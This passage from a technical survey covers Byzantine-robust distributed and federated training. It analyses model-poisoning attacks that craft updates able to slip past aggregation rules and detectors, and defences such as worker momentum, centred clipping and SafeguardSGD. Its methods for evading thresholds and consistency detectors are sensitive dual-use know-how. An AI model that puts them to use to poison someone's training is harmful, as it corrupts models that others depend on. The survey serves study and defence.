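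With 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, a majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest values in addition to its own 24. The fraction is $48/50 = 0.96$, which gives $z = 1.75$. The 24 Byzantine workers all report a value 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If two honest workers report higher values, the forged value is the median, and a filter that discards extremes will remove those two honest values first.

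This calculation slightly overstates what the attacker can do, because it divides by all 50 workers although only 26 are honest. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* quotes a version that divides by the honest workers alone, which gives a fraction of $24/26$ and lowers $z$ to about 1.43.

The experiments used a much smaller share of Byzantine workers, 12 out of 51. The attacker then needs 14 honest values further out than its own to capture the median, and the original formula gives a $z$ of only about 0.6 (the reviewer's version gives 0.36). Yet the experiments on MNIST used a $z$ of 1.5, a value justified by the example with 24 of 50. Only two or three of the 39 honest values would normally lie more than 1.5 standard deviations out in that direction. The forged value is therefore far from the median, so capturing the median cannot explain why the attack worked. The explanation must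 lie in how each rule treats a cluster of identical, moderately unusual vectors.

### Why plain averaging lost the least

The main test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, used 20% Byzantine workers and a shift of one standard deviation. The network was small even by 2019 standards and reached only 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The drops in accuracy below are relative to that figure.

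| Rule | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |

In a separate experiment, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg measured how much harm a shift does by itself by removing the defence and shifting every worker's values by the same amount. A shift of half a standard deviation cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 28.4%, and a shift of one standard deviation cut it to 20.9%.

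Krum's result is almost the same as the second figure, which suggests that Krum selected the forged vector nearly every time. A rough calculation for 10 Byzantine workers out of 51 supports this. Suppose the noise is independent across $d$ coordinates, each with standard deviation $s$. The squared distance between two honest vectors, or between an honest vector and a forged one, is then about $2ds^2$. But the forged vectors are identical, so each has nine neighbours at distance zero. For each vector, Krum adds up the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. The total is about $78ds^2$ for an honest vector and $60ds^2$ for a forged one.

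The trimmed mean in these tests averages the $n-2b$ values nearest the median, here 31 out of 51. If the honest values are normally distributed, the forged ones raise the median by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the rule keeps most of them. It discards roughly 20 honest values, about 14 on the low side and 6 on the high side. The discarded low values would have offset the forged ones, so without them the output moves by nearly half a standard deviation. Ten workers out of 51 can shift a plain average, which keeps every value, by only a fifth of a standard deviation.

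Bulyan's Krum stage selects 31 vectors. If these include all ten forged ones, the forged share rises from a fifth to a third before the coordinate-wise stage begins.

Averaging is still unsafe. It did well here because the attacker sent modest vectors, but a single worker can dictate the whole update by sending an enormous one. To rely on averaging, the server would need to know in advance which attack was coming. *A Little Is Enough* also describes a combined attack, in which one worker sends an oversized vector to defeat averaging while the others send subtly altered vectors. An attacker can also use the same range of small, hidden changes for other aims, such as planting a backdoor that makes the model misclassify chosen inputs.

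### A bounded error need not point downhill

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta attacked the direction of the update in *Fall of Empires*, a month after Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg's paper. They observed that robust rules limit the distance between the output $a$ and the true gradient $g$, whereas descent depends on their inner product. If $\langle g, a\rangle$ is negative, a small step raises the loss.

In one coordinate, three honest workers might send $-0.1$, $0.1$ and $0.3$, with mean $0.1$, while two Byzantine workers send $-4$ and $-2$. The median is then $-0.1$, which is an honest worker's value and only 0.2 from the honest mean, but it has the wrong sign, so the parameter moves the wrong way. The two Byzantine values are crude outliers, but their size doesn't affect the median. They shift it because they are both on the low side.

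*Fall of Empires* proves a general version for $n = 2b+1$, the largest number of Byzantine workers that the median tolerates. If all of them send very low values, the median is the smallest honest value. In expectation this lies at least $s/\sqrt{n-b-1}$ below the mean, where $s$ is the smallest standard deviation of the noise in any coordinate. The attack therefore reverses the expected update whenever

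$$\max_j |g_j| < \frac{s}{\sqrt{n-b-1}}.$$

With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the right-hand side is $0.29s$. This holds for any noise distribution, but the attack is much stronger when the noise is normal. The smallest of 13 normal values is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, so the median points the wrong way for gradients up to that size. The same attack moves the median less when there are fewer Byzantine workers, by only about $0.3s$ with 10 out of 51, as in the CIFAR-10 test above.

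Krum would ignore a large reversed vector, so the attack on it uses a small one. The Byzantine workers all send the honest mean multiplied by a small negative number, $-\epsilon$. Because their vectors are identical, they lower one another's Krum scores. In an example with honest values $0$, $0.02$, $0.14$, $0.26$, $0.38$ and $0.5$, three workers sending $-0.1$ get the lowest score, 0.0244 against 0.0304 for the best honest value, so Krum selects $-0.1$.

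The experiments trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, nearly the maximum number of them Byzantine. Krum failed for values of $\epsilon$ up to 1 but withstood $\epsilon = 10$. The median failed for every positive value tested, and training with it made no progress even when the Byzantine workers sent zeros. Earlier tests had missed these weaknesses because of the attacks they used. Blanchard and colleagues had scaled the reversed gradient to a large length, which Krum handles well, and Yin and colleagues had used wrong labels, which probably produced bad values on both sides of the honest ones.

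These attacks don't contradict the earlier theorems. If the output is within distance $r$ of the true gradient, then

$$\langle g, a\rangle \ge \lVert g\rVert\,(\lVert g\rVert - r),$$

so the update still points downhill as long as the gradient is longer than $r$. Closer to a stationary point the guarantee runs out, and both 2019 attacks exploit exactly that region. A reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* asked whether its message was therefore a tautology, namely that defences fail outside their working hypothesis. Formally it comes close to one, but the hypothesis fails in ordinary training, as the enormous minibatches that Krum would need already suggested.

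The same reviews included a better objection to the claim of defeating all existing defences. DRACO, a 2018 method, has several workers compute the same gradients, so it can recover the correct result whatever the Byzantine workers send. This redundancy avoids the statistical problem but requires more computation.

### How a constant bias accumulates

A loss with a single parameter is enough to see why a small error matters more when it keeps its direction. Let $f(x) = \mu x^2/2$, where $\mu$ is the curvature. The true gradient is $\mu x$, and suppose the server always receives $\mu x + e$ instead. Each step is then

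$$x^{t+1} = x^t - \gamma(\mu x^t + e) = (1-\gamma\mu)\,x^t - \gamma e.$$

Starting at the minimum, $x^0 = 0$, the parameter after $t$ steps is

$$x^t = -\frac{e}{\mu}\left(1-(1-\gamma\mu)^t\right).$$

It comes to rest at distance $e/\mu$ from the minimum, where the true gradient exactly cancels the bias. The loss there is

$$f\left(-\frac{e}{\mu}\right) = \frac{e^2}{2\mu}.$$

With $\mu = 0.01$, $e = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the first step moves the parameter by only 0.01 and barely changes the loss. But the parameter keeps moving for several thousand steps and settles 10 units away, a thousand times the length of the first step, where the loss is 0.5.

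If the error is instead $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ at random, with equal probability in each round, the individual errors are as large as before but mostly cancel. The typical distance from the minimum is about $e\sqrt{\gamma/(2\mu)} = 0.22$, and the average loss is about $\gamma e^2/4 = 0.00025$, two thousand times smaller than with the constant bias. A step size ten times smaller would reduce the loss from the random errors tenfold, but the biased run would still end at a loss of 0.5 and take ten times as long to get there.

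A bias of size $e$ moves the parameter further when the loss is flatter, but the squared gradient at the resting point is $e^2$ whatever the curvature. The stationarity error therefore measures the size of the bias but not how much it raises the loss. If an attack shifts every coordinate by half a standard deviation, as the trimmed mean nearly allowed in the CIFAR-10 test, the squared gradient norm settles at $0.25\sigma^2$. For $\sigma = 10$ that is 25, about 900 times the attack-free figure of 0.028.

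Ruan and colleagues use the same mechanism to prove that an error floor is unavoidable. They construct an aggregation rule whose error stays within its permitted bound in each round but always points the same way, so that training minimises a skewed loss, which in the example above is $\mu x^2/2 + ex$. Their floor is of order $\kappa\sigma^2$ for the squared gradient norm and $\kappa\sigma^2/\mu$ for the loss, which matches the quadratic example when $e^2$ is replaced by $\kappa\sigma^2$. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi had already proved that rules without memory of earlier rounds cannot avoid a floor of this kind.

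Bias also builds up when there is no server. In gossip training, each machine repeatedly averages with its neighbours. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) finds that further rounds of robust averaging shrink the variance while the bias accumulates. One round is guaranteed to reduce the total error, but several in a row may increase it.

### Attacks tuned to the aggregation rule

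Later attacks search for the most harmful vector that a given defence would accept, instead of using a fixed formula. Much of this research concerns federated learning, where the workers are phones or organisations that do not share their data. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* formulates the attack as an optimisation problem and applies it to four robust methods. This attack, usually called the Fang attack, is designed to push each round's aggregate as far as possible from the value it would have without an attack.

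Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, simplify the search. They fix a harmful direction $p$, for example the reverse of the honest average $\bar g$, and look for the largest $\lambda$ such that the forged vector

$$v = \bar g + \lambda p$$

still gets past the defence. An attacker who knows the server's rule can test $v$ against it directly. One who doesn't can keep $v$ within a small ball around the honest vectors, since robust rules generally reject what is far away. One variant of this, Min-Sum, compares total distances. As *SoK* (2025) describes it, the forged vector's summed distance to the honest vectors must stay below the sums that honest vectors themselves have.

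Keeping the aggregation rule secret offered little protection. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, and without access to honest workers' gradients, the attack tuned to the rule reduced accuracy by 45.6%, and the one designed without knowledge of it reduced accuracy by 44.5%. Under the same conditions, the Fang attack reduced accuracy by 11.8% and A Little Is Enough by 30.0%. Testing a server against only the 2019 attacks will therefore overestimate its robustness.

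Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also propose a defence called divide-and-conquer (DnC). It finds the direction in which the received vectors vary most, projects every vector onto it, and removes the fixed fraction with the largest projections. DnC first reduces the number of dimensions to keep the computation manageable for large models.

Looking at directions instead of distances can reveal a shift that is small in every coordinate. A vector shifted by one standard deviation in each of a million coordinates looks ordinary in any one of them, but if the noise is independent across coordinates, the vector is $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$ standard deviations from the mean along the direction of the shift. Real gradient noise is correlated, so the contrast is weaker, but several workers shifted in the same direction still create unusually large variation along it.

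In tests on CIFAR-10, DnC cut the worst loss of accuracy from 36.8% under earlier defences to 6.1% with AlexNet, and from 32.5% to 6.3% with VGG11. These figures are more credible than results against old attacks alone because they include an attack designed specifically against DnC, which did more harm than any other. The theoretical guarantee assumes that honest workers draw from the same data distribution. On FEMNIST, where they do not, DnC's reported advantage is clearest when the attacker cannot see honest updates.

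### Keeping one direction for the whole run

The effects of attacks that do the most harm in each round can cancel out over many rounds. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured how often the forged update to a parameter changed sign from one round to the next. They trained on MNIST with trimmed mean and one fake client for every five genuine ones. In roughly the first 1,000 rounds of the Fang attack, about 10% of signs flipped per round and the model had a high error rate. The flipping rate then rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

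These reversals greatly reduce how far the attacker can move a parameter. A thousand one-unit pushes in the same direction move it by 1,000 units, before any correction by honest gradients. If the sign flips from one round to the next with an independent probability of 0.4, the typical displacement is only about 39 units.

In the PoisonedFL attack, the attacker picks a random direction for every parameter at the start of training and keeps it throughout. The attacker needs no information about honest updates, because a large enough move in a random direction ruins a model. The attacker watches the global model to check whether it is drifting as intended. If it isn't, the defence is probably filtering out the forged updates, and the attacker makes them smaller. On five datasets the attack broke eight defences, often reducing the model to random guessing.

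One of the defences, FLDetector, uses several rounds. It flags workers whose updates are inconsistent over time, so it misses an attacker whose updates are perfectly consistent. Xie, Fang and Gong then tried a detector that flags workers whose signs never change. They found that the attacker could evade it by flipping a small random portion of signs in each round, with little loss of effect. Using past rounds is therefore not enough by itself, and what the server or the workers compute from them also matters.

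An attack can work even if the compromised devices never communicate. Compromising 20% of a million phones means controlling 200,000 devices, and Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, consider it impractical for them all to exchange messages in every round. In their attack, each device independently computes its honest update, adds a perturbation in a direction fixed beforehand, and sets the perturbation's size from the global models it has received so far. Malware could install the same instructions on every device, so the perturbations would still point the same way. Across six datasets, the attack got past five robust aggregation rules and three other defences.

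One possible remedy is to give the server a small clean dataset. FLTrust scores each update by its similarity to one that the server computes on such data, but Xie, Fang and Gong report that PoisonedFL broke eight defences, including FLTrust. Mouri and colleagues accept that trusted data can help against poisoned updates, but object that it violates the federated learning principle that the server holds no client data. This objection would not apply to a company training on its own machines.

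Without trusted data, the most promising results come from changing what the workers send. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) describes robust rules alone as vulnerable to small biases that accumulate over time, and adds momentum for that reason. In 2026, Ruan and colleagues tested the A Little Is Enough attack against Krum, trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, with 4 Byzantine workers out of 17. They trained a small network on MNIST and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using minibatches of one and four examples to make the noise large. In both cases, results improved when workers sent a running average of past gradients instead of the latest one, but they were still worse than training on the honest workers alone.

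## Using the past, with momentum and memory of each worker, 2020–2021

Averaging a worker's messages over many rounds exposes a small bias that the noise in a single round would hide. In 2021, Karimireddy and colleagues used this to design a training method and proved that it converges for nonconvex losses. They also showed that the older rules have two faults, one of which is unrelated to attackers.

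### Medians can fail when everybody is honest

Krum and the medians return a point near the middle of the received vectors, which can be far from the mean. Suppose the true gradient is 0 and each of an odd number of honest workers reports $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The average approaches 0 as the number of workers grows, but the median and Krum always output $+1$ or $-1$, so their error remains as large as a single worker's.

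In this symmetric case the errors at least cancel over many rounds, but they don't if the noise is lopsided. If workers report $+1$ with probability 0.6 and $-1.5$ with probability 0.4, the mean is still 0, but the median of a large group is almost always $+1$ and pushes the parameter the same way every round.

Smooth distributions with a single peak can cause the same problem. The paper's example is the density $p(x) = 3x^{-4}$ for $x \ge 1$, which has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. Its median is $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$, because the long right tail raises the mean much more than the median. Adding workers only brings the sample median closer to 1.26. If gradient noise has this shape, training with the median settles where the true gradient is 0.24, so the squared gradient is about $0.08\sigma^2$ even without any Byzantine workers.

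Karimireddy and colleagues produced the effect on MNIST by making each digit class half as large as the one before. They shuffled the data, split it equally among 16 honest workers and used minibatches of one example, so each gradient came from a single class, and about three quarters came from the two largest. Training with Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median reached at most 75% accuracy, which is the share of those two classes in the data, and the model learned nothing about the other eight.

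Trimmed mean avoided this ceiling, but the listed settings tie the amount of trimming to the number of attackers, so with no attackers it would trim nothing and be the plain average. Larger minibatches also help, as they did with the median's skewness term. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that medians may be good enough for standard image tasks with large batches. They warn against medians mainly for imbalanced data and language tasks, where a few gradients can be very large.

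### Why the server must know who sent what

The other fault affects every method that ignores which worker sent each vector. A method is permutation-invariant if shuffling the sender labels on the received vectors, with a fresh shuffle in each round, never changes the resulting model. Krum, trimmed mean, Bulyan and the medians all have this property. So does a server that applies momentum to the output of one of these rules. Although it uses information from earlier rounds, the shuffling doesn't change the rule's output in any round.

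For any permutation-invariant method, Karimireddy and colleagues construct a strongly convex problem on which the expected loss stays at least of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$ above its minimum, where $\mu$ is the curvature. The proof compares two training runs that look the same to the server. For example, 300 workers, of which up to 60 may be Byzantine ($\delta = 0.2$), could be training a model with one parameter.

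- **Run A:** every worker is honest and the loss is $\mu x^2/2 - Gx$. With probability $\delta/6 = 1/30$ a worker draws a rare, influential example and its gradient is $\mu x - \sqrt{30}\,\sigma$. Otherwise its gradient is $\mu x$. The average is $\mu x - \sigma/\sqrt{30}$, so $G = \sigma/\sqrt{30}$ and the minimum is at $G/\mu$.
- **Run B:** the loss is $\mu x^2/2$, with its minimum at 0, and honest workers always send exactly $\mu x$. In each round some Byzantine workers send $\mu x - \sqrt{30}\,\sigma$, as many as would have drawn the rare example in run A.

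In run A, about ten workers per round draw the rare example. Run B can reproduce this as long as that number stays at or below 60, which it does for more than a million rounds with probability at least one half. The server therefore receives the same collection of numbers in both runs and must give the same answer, although the minima are in different places. Stopping halfway between the minima leaves a squared gradient of $\delta\sigma^2/24$ in both runs, or 0.83 for $\sigma = 10$, and further steps cannot reduce it.

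The two runs differ only in which workers send the odd values. In run A these workers change each time, while in run B they are always the same 60 machines. If the server counted how often each worker sent an odd value, the difference would soon be clear.

### Worker momentum

The simplest way to use this information is to let each worker average its own gradients. One round then goes as follows.

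1. Worker $i$ computes its minibatch gradient $g_i^t$ at the current parameters.
2. It updates its running average, which starts from its first gradient:

$$m_i^t = \beta\, m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_i^t.$$

3. It sends $m_i^t$ to the server in place of $g_i^t$.
4. The server applies a robust rule to the $n$ averages and takes a step.

A gradient that is $k$ rounds old has weight $(1-\beta)\beta^k$ in the average. Noise from different rounds is independent, so once the average has settled, the variance of its noise is at most

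$$\sigma^2(1-\beta)^2\sum_{k\ge0}\beta^{2k} = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2.$$

The weights add up to one, so a constant bias passes through at full size.

| $\beta$ | Rounds averaged, roughly | Variance of the remaining noise | Standard deviation | A bias of $\sigma$, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma$ | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | $0.053\,\sigma^2$ | $0.23\,\sigma$ | 4.4 |
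| 0.99 | 100 | $0.0050\,\sigma^2$ | $0.071\,\sigma$ | 14 |

A Byzantine worker doesn't have to average anything and can still hide a bias within the honest workers' spread, but momentum forces that bias to be smaller. If the largest bias an attacker can get past the server is proportional to the honest workers' standard deviation, the squared gradient norm at which training stalls falls by a factor of 19 for $\beta = 0.9$ and 199 for $\beta = 0.99$.

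Each worker's average contains gradients from old parameters, so the workers' common direction is out of date, and the server has to take shorter steps when $\beta$ is larger. The proof sets $1-\beta = 8L\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the step size and $L$ the smoothness constant. The delay does not make honest workers look different from one another. If they all draw from the same data distribution, they have the same true gradient at every past step, so the delay moves all their averages together.

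With plain averaging, momentum can be applied by either the workers or the server with the same result, because both operations are linear. With a robust rule the order matters. If the server averages over time only after aggregating, the rule's inputs still contain the full noise of each round, and an error that always points the same way survives the averaging. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, nevertheless apply momentum at the server, because their workers are small devices that come and go, and keeping a running average on each one is inconvenient. They also point out that worker momentum runs into problems when workers hold different data. Their method is meant to save communication rounds, but the lower bound above still applies when it is combined with a permutation-invariant rule, and they acknowledge that the underlying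 rule limits its resilience.

### Centred clipping

The convergence proof needs a rule whose error vanishes when no worker is Byzantine, and the medians lack this property. Let $\rho^2$ bound the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues require the expected squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average to be at most $c\,\delta\rho^2$, for some constant $c$. No rule can achieve an error of smaller order than $\delta\rho^2$ within a single round, however many workers there are.

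They propose a rule called centred clipping.

1. Start from a guess $v$, normally the previous round's output.
2. For each received vector $m_i$, compute the difference $m_i - v$. If it is longer than a radius $\tau$, shrink it to length $\tau$.
3. Add the average of these differences to $v$:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (m_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

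4. Output $v$, or repeat steps 2 and 3 for a better estimate.

In the earlier seven-worker example, suppose $v = (2,2)$ and $\tau = 5$. The honest workers' differences from $v$ all have length at most 5, so clipping leaves them unchanged, and they sum to $(6,0)$. Worker 7's difference is $(-41,-28)$, which clipping shrinks to about $(-4.1,-2.8)$. One pass gives $(2.27, 1.60)$, at distance 0.84 from the honest mean of $(3,2)$. No single worker can move the result by more than $\tau/n$, which is 0.71 here.

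Centred clipping measures length from a recent estimate, so its radius needs to cover only the disagreement between honest workers, which momentum makes small. The simple length cap in the first section measured length from zero, so its radius had to be as large as a whole gradient. Centred clipping takes order $nd$ computation, as averaging does, and one pass was usually enough in the experiments.

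The proved guarantee is much weaker than the experiments suggest. For $\delta \le 0.1$, after $l$ passes from a starting point $v_0$, the expected squared distance from the honest average is at most

$$3\,(9.7\,\delta)^l\;\mathbb E\lVert v_0 - \bar x\rVert^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2,$$

where $\bar x$ is the honest average. With a tenth of the workers Byzantine, each pass shrinks the first term by only 3%, and the second term is $400\rho^2$. That allows an error 20 times as large as the typical distance between two honest workers, so picking one honest worker at random would carry a better guarantee, if only the server could identify one. The constant falls to about 30 if the starting point is already within distance $\rho$ of the true mean and independent of the honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants.

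### The floor disappears

After the first rounds, the spread $\rho^2$ of the honest averages is about $2\sigma^2(1-\beta)$. With $1-\beta = 8L\gamma$, the rule's squared error is therefore of order $c\,\delta L\gamma\sigma^2$. It has become proportional to the step size, and the bound on the stationarity error takes the same shape as in attack-free training. Leaving out numerical constants and smaller terms,

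$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla f(x^t)\rVert^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{\Delta}{\gamma T} + L\gamma\sigma^2\left(\frac1n + c\,\delta\right).$$

The only change is that $1/n$ has become $1/n + c\,\delta$. A step size of order $1/\sqrt T$ balances the two terms. If we also treat $L$, $\Delta$ and $c$ as constants, the rate is of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac1n+\delta\right)}.$$

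This goes to zero as training continues, so there is no error floor. But $\beta$ has to approach 1 as $T$ grows, with $1-\beta$ also of order $1/\sqrt T$. A run with a fixed $\beta$ still has an error floor, though a lower one.

For $n = 25$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the sum $1/n + \delta$ is 0.24, six times its attack-free value of 0.04. Reaching the same accuracy therefore takes about six times as many steps, and the 25 workers do about as well as four honest ones would. Adding workers barely helps, because the sum stays above 0.2 as long as a fifth of them are Byzantine, so even an unlimited number would do no better than five honest workers.

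The factor of six assumes that $c$ is about 1. With the proved value of 4000 for centred clipping, the same calculation gives a factor of 20,001, and $\delta = 0.2$ is outside the range covered by the proof. The theorem establishes how the error depends on $T$, $n$ and $\delta$, but it cannot be used to plan the length of a run. In 2026 Ruan and colleagues confirmed that worker momentum removes the error floor caused by gradient noise for a broader class of rules, but they did not improve the order of the rate.

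A variant gets there in fewer steps. Each worker corrects its running average for the movement of the parameters by evaluating the same minibatch at the new and the old point:

$$d_i^t = g_i^t(x^{t-1}) + \beta\left(d_i^{t-1} - g_i^t(x^{t-2})\right).$$

The stationarity error then shrinks like $T^{-2/3}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$, so a tenfold reduction takes about 32 times as many steps instead of 100. However, each step requires two gradients, and the proof uses the same extra smoothness assumption as the variance-reduction methods in the first section.

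### How well momentum worked in tests

Karimireddy and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and minibatches of 32. They tested five aggregation rules, including centred clipping, with momentum $\beta = 0$, 0.9 and 0.99 against four attacks, including the two from 2019. Without momentum, the A Little Is Enough attack markedly reduced accuracy under every rule. Momentum generally improved all five rules, and training was more stable with $\beta = 0.99$ than with 0.9. Centred clipping did best in almost every test and performed nearly as well under the 2019 attacks as training without an attack.

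The paper is inconsistent about how many workers were Byzantine. The main text gives 11 for the inner-product attack from *Fall of Empires* and 5 for the others, while the appendix gives 11 throughout. The appendix reports a shift of 1.06 standard deviations for A Little Is Enough, which matches the formula for 11 attackers. With 5, the shift would be about 0.25. Both 5 and 11 attackers are well beyond the tenth of all workers that the theory of centred clipping covers, so these results depend on the particular attacks. There were as few as two runs per setting.

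El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, who had proposed Bulyan, ran a larger set of experiments in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021). They tested worker momentum in 736 configurations covering two attacks and six defences, with five runs of each. Whenever an attack had reduced the best accuracy by at least 20%, moving the momentum to the workers raised the accuracy again. The gain was at least 20% in more than 60% of these cases.

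### Keeping score of each worker

A parallel line of work keeps a record of each worker on the server and expels those whose record looks wrong, whereas momentum methods expel no one. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li began it in 2018 with *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Their server tracks two running averages for each worker, one of the gradients it has sent and one of the inner product between each gradient and the model's displacement from its starting point at that round. An honest worker's averages stay within order $1/\sqrt k$ of the correct values after $k$ rounds, so the server permanently removes any worker that strays further from the median. Training can then continue without a restart.

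For smooth convex losses, this brings the loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum in a number of steps of order

$$\frac1\epsilon + \frac{1}{n\epsilon^2} + \frac{\delta^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. A lower bound in the same paper matches the last two terms. The method does not carry over to neural networks, however. When Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, ran it on a ResNet, they found a simple attack that made it expel most of the honest workers, diverge or settle on a very poor model.

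Their own method, SafeguardSGD, is for nonconvex losses:

1. For each worker it still trusts, the server adds up the gradients received since the start of a short window and since the start of a long one.
2. For each window it finds a median worker, one whose sum lies within a set threshold of the sums of more than half of all workers.
3. It expels every worker whose sum is more than twice the threshold away from the median worker's, in either window.
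4. It takes a step using the plain average of the gradients from the workers it trusted at the start of the round.

Honest noise partly cancels, so an honest worker's sum drifts from the median in proportion to $\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds, while a constant bias makes a worker's sum drift in proportion to $t$. In the experiments, the A Little Is Enough attack shifted gradients by 0.3 standard deviations, which adds up to 300 standard deviations after 1,000 rounds, compared with about 32 for honest noise. An attacker can stay below the threshold, but doing so also limits its total influence over the window.

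The method needs on the order of $(\delta^2 + 1/n)\Delta/\epsilon^4$ steps to reach a gradient norm of $\epsilon$. It also escapes saddle points and finds approximate local minima if small random perturbations are added, but this increases the number of steps by a factor of $d$.

The Byzantine term is $\delta^2$, compared with $\delta$ for worker momentum. For 25 workers and $\delta = 0.2$, $1/n + \delta^2$ is 0.08, so the slowdown is a factor of two instead of six. The improvement comes from assuming that every honest gradient lies within a fixed distance of the true one. Karimireddy and colleagues bound only the variance, and their lower-bound example relied on rare honest gradients more than five standard deviations from the mean. Under the stronger assumption, such gradients cannot move arbitrarily far from the true one as $\delta$ shrinks, and attackers who make up a fraction $\delta$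 of the workers can shift the average by only about $\delta$ times the fixed distance.

Karimireddy and colleagues object that this assumption rules out even normally distributed noise. The objection holds for heavy-tailed noise, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that allowing noise with tails about as thin as a normal distribution's changes their results only by logarithmic factors.

The experiments used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 4 of 10 workers Byzantine. Training on honest gradients alone reached 91.7%.

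| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough, shift of 0.3 | 91.8% | 22.0% | 21.4% | 21.5% |
| Reversed gradient | 92.1% | 59.7% | 22.0% | 57.0% |
| Gradient 1,000 steps old | 91.4% | 74.4% | 29.4% | 61.8% |
| Wrong labels | 92.4% | 83.1% | 31.9% | 83.2% |
| Reversed gradient times 0.6 | 89.3% | 23.1% | 21.4% | 12.5% |

The last attack was designed to stay just below SafeguardSGD's thresholds. SafeguardSGD never caught it, but the attack lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Four of the ten workers were Byzantine, one more than Krum allows, but even with three, Krum reached only 22.4% accuracy under the A Little Is Enough attack.

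These results depend on well-chosen thresholds, and setting them required a trial run on a worker known to be honest. SafeguardSGD also expels a worker only after using its latest gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues exploited this delay by having 4 of 10 workers send random vectors with a standard deviation of $10^8$, either in the first round or after 2,000 rounds of honest behaviour. One such round permanently ruined the model, while centred clipping was unaffected even without momentum. The theory of SafeguardSGD assumes that the server separately filters out extremely large vectors. Such a filter would be easy to add, but the algorithm as written does not include one.

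### When bad workers change places

Both momentum and scorekeeping rely on the same workers staying Byzantine throughout training, and no method can remove the error floor if the set of Byzantine workers changes every round. Real faults lie between these extremes. A machine may overheat for an hour and then recover, or an attacker may take over a different device each day.

SafeguardSGD can readmit all expelled workers at the end of each long window, and in the experiments it withstood the A Little Is Enough attack with a reset every six passes over the data. This handles changes in which workers are Byzantine when those changes coincide with the resets. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, allow changes at any time and study how many a method can tolerate.

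A long memory is harmful when the Byzantine workers change during training, because a worker that has just become honest again still sends an average full of its earlier bad gradients. Dorfman and colleagues construct an attack that changes which workers are Byzantine in only about $\sqrt T$ of the $T$ rounds and biases all the workers' momentum at once. They also trained on MNIST with 17 workers, drawing a new set of 8 Byzantine ones every $K$ rounds. Momentum with $\beta = 0.99$ failed at $K = 100$, while $\beta = 0.9$ still worked at $K = 20$. These results roughly match the length of the memory, which is 100 rounds for $\beta = 0.99$ and 10 for $\beta = 0.9$.

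Their method, DynaBRO, keeps its memory within a single round. Very large minibatches would leave attackers little room to hide, but computing one in every round is too expensive. DynaBRO gets the same average effect by computing them rarely:

1. In each round the server draws a random number $J$, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
2. Workers compute gradients on minibatches of size 1, $2^{J-1}$ and $2^J$, all at the current parameters.
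3. The server applies a robust rule to each size separately, which gives $a_0$, $a_{J-1}$ and $a_J$.
4. It takes a step along $a_0 + 2^J(a_J - a_{J-1})$, or along $a_0$ alone if $2^J$ is larger than $T$.

The value $J = j$ occurs with probability $2^{-j}$, which cancels the factor $2^j$. The expected step is therefore $a_0 + (a_1 - a_0) + (a_2 - a_1) + \dots$, which reduces to the last aggregate, computed from a minibatch of about $T$ examples. The bias is as small as if every worker had used that many examples in every round, but each worker computes only on the order of $\log T$ gradients per round on average, or about 13 for $T = 10{,}000$. Taking differences makes individual steps noisier, but only by a logarithmic factor.

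Changes between rounds now do no harm. A change in the middle of a round can still corrupt the difference $a_J - a_{J-1}$, so DynaBRO falls back on $a_0$ whenever this difference is larger than noise from honest workers would explain. The method, again assuming bounded noise, then keeps its usual convergence rate even if such changes occur in about $\sqrt T$ rounds (on the order of a hundred for $T = 10{,}000$).

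Dorfman and colleagues left the filter out of their experiments and gave all methods the same total number of gradient computations. On MNIST, DynaBRO's accuracy was stable for every $K$ from 5 to 100. On CIFAR-10, they let each of 25 workers turn Byzantine at random for a fixed number of rounds. When roughly a tenth of the workers were Byzantine at a time, momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ did slightly better than DynaBRO. When about a third were, and sometimes more than half, DynaBRO did clearly better. In all these tests, the workers had data from the same distribution. Dorfman and colleagues report that applying the method directly to workers with different data gives suboptimal bounds.

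## One definition of robustness and the rates that follow from it, 2022–2026

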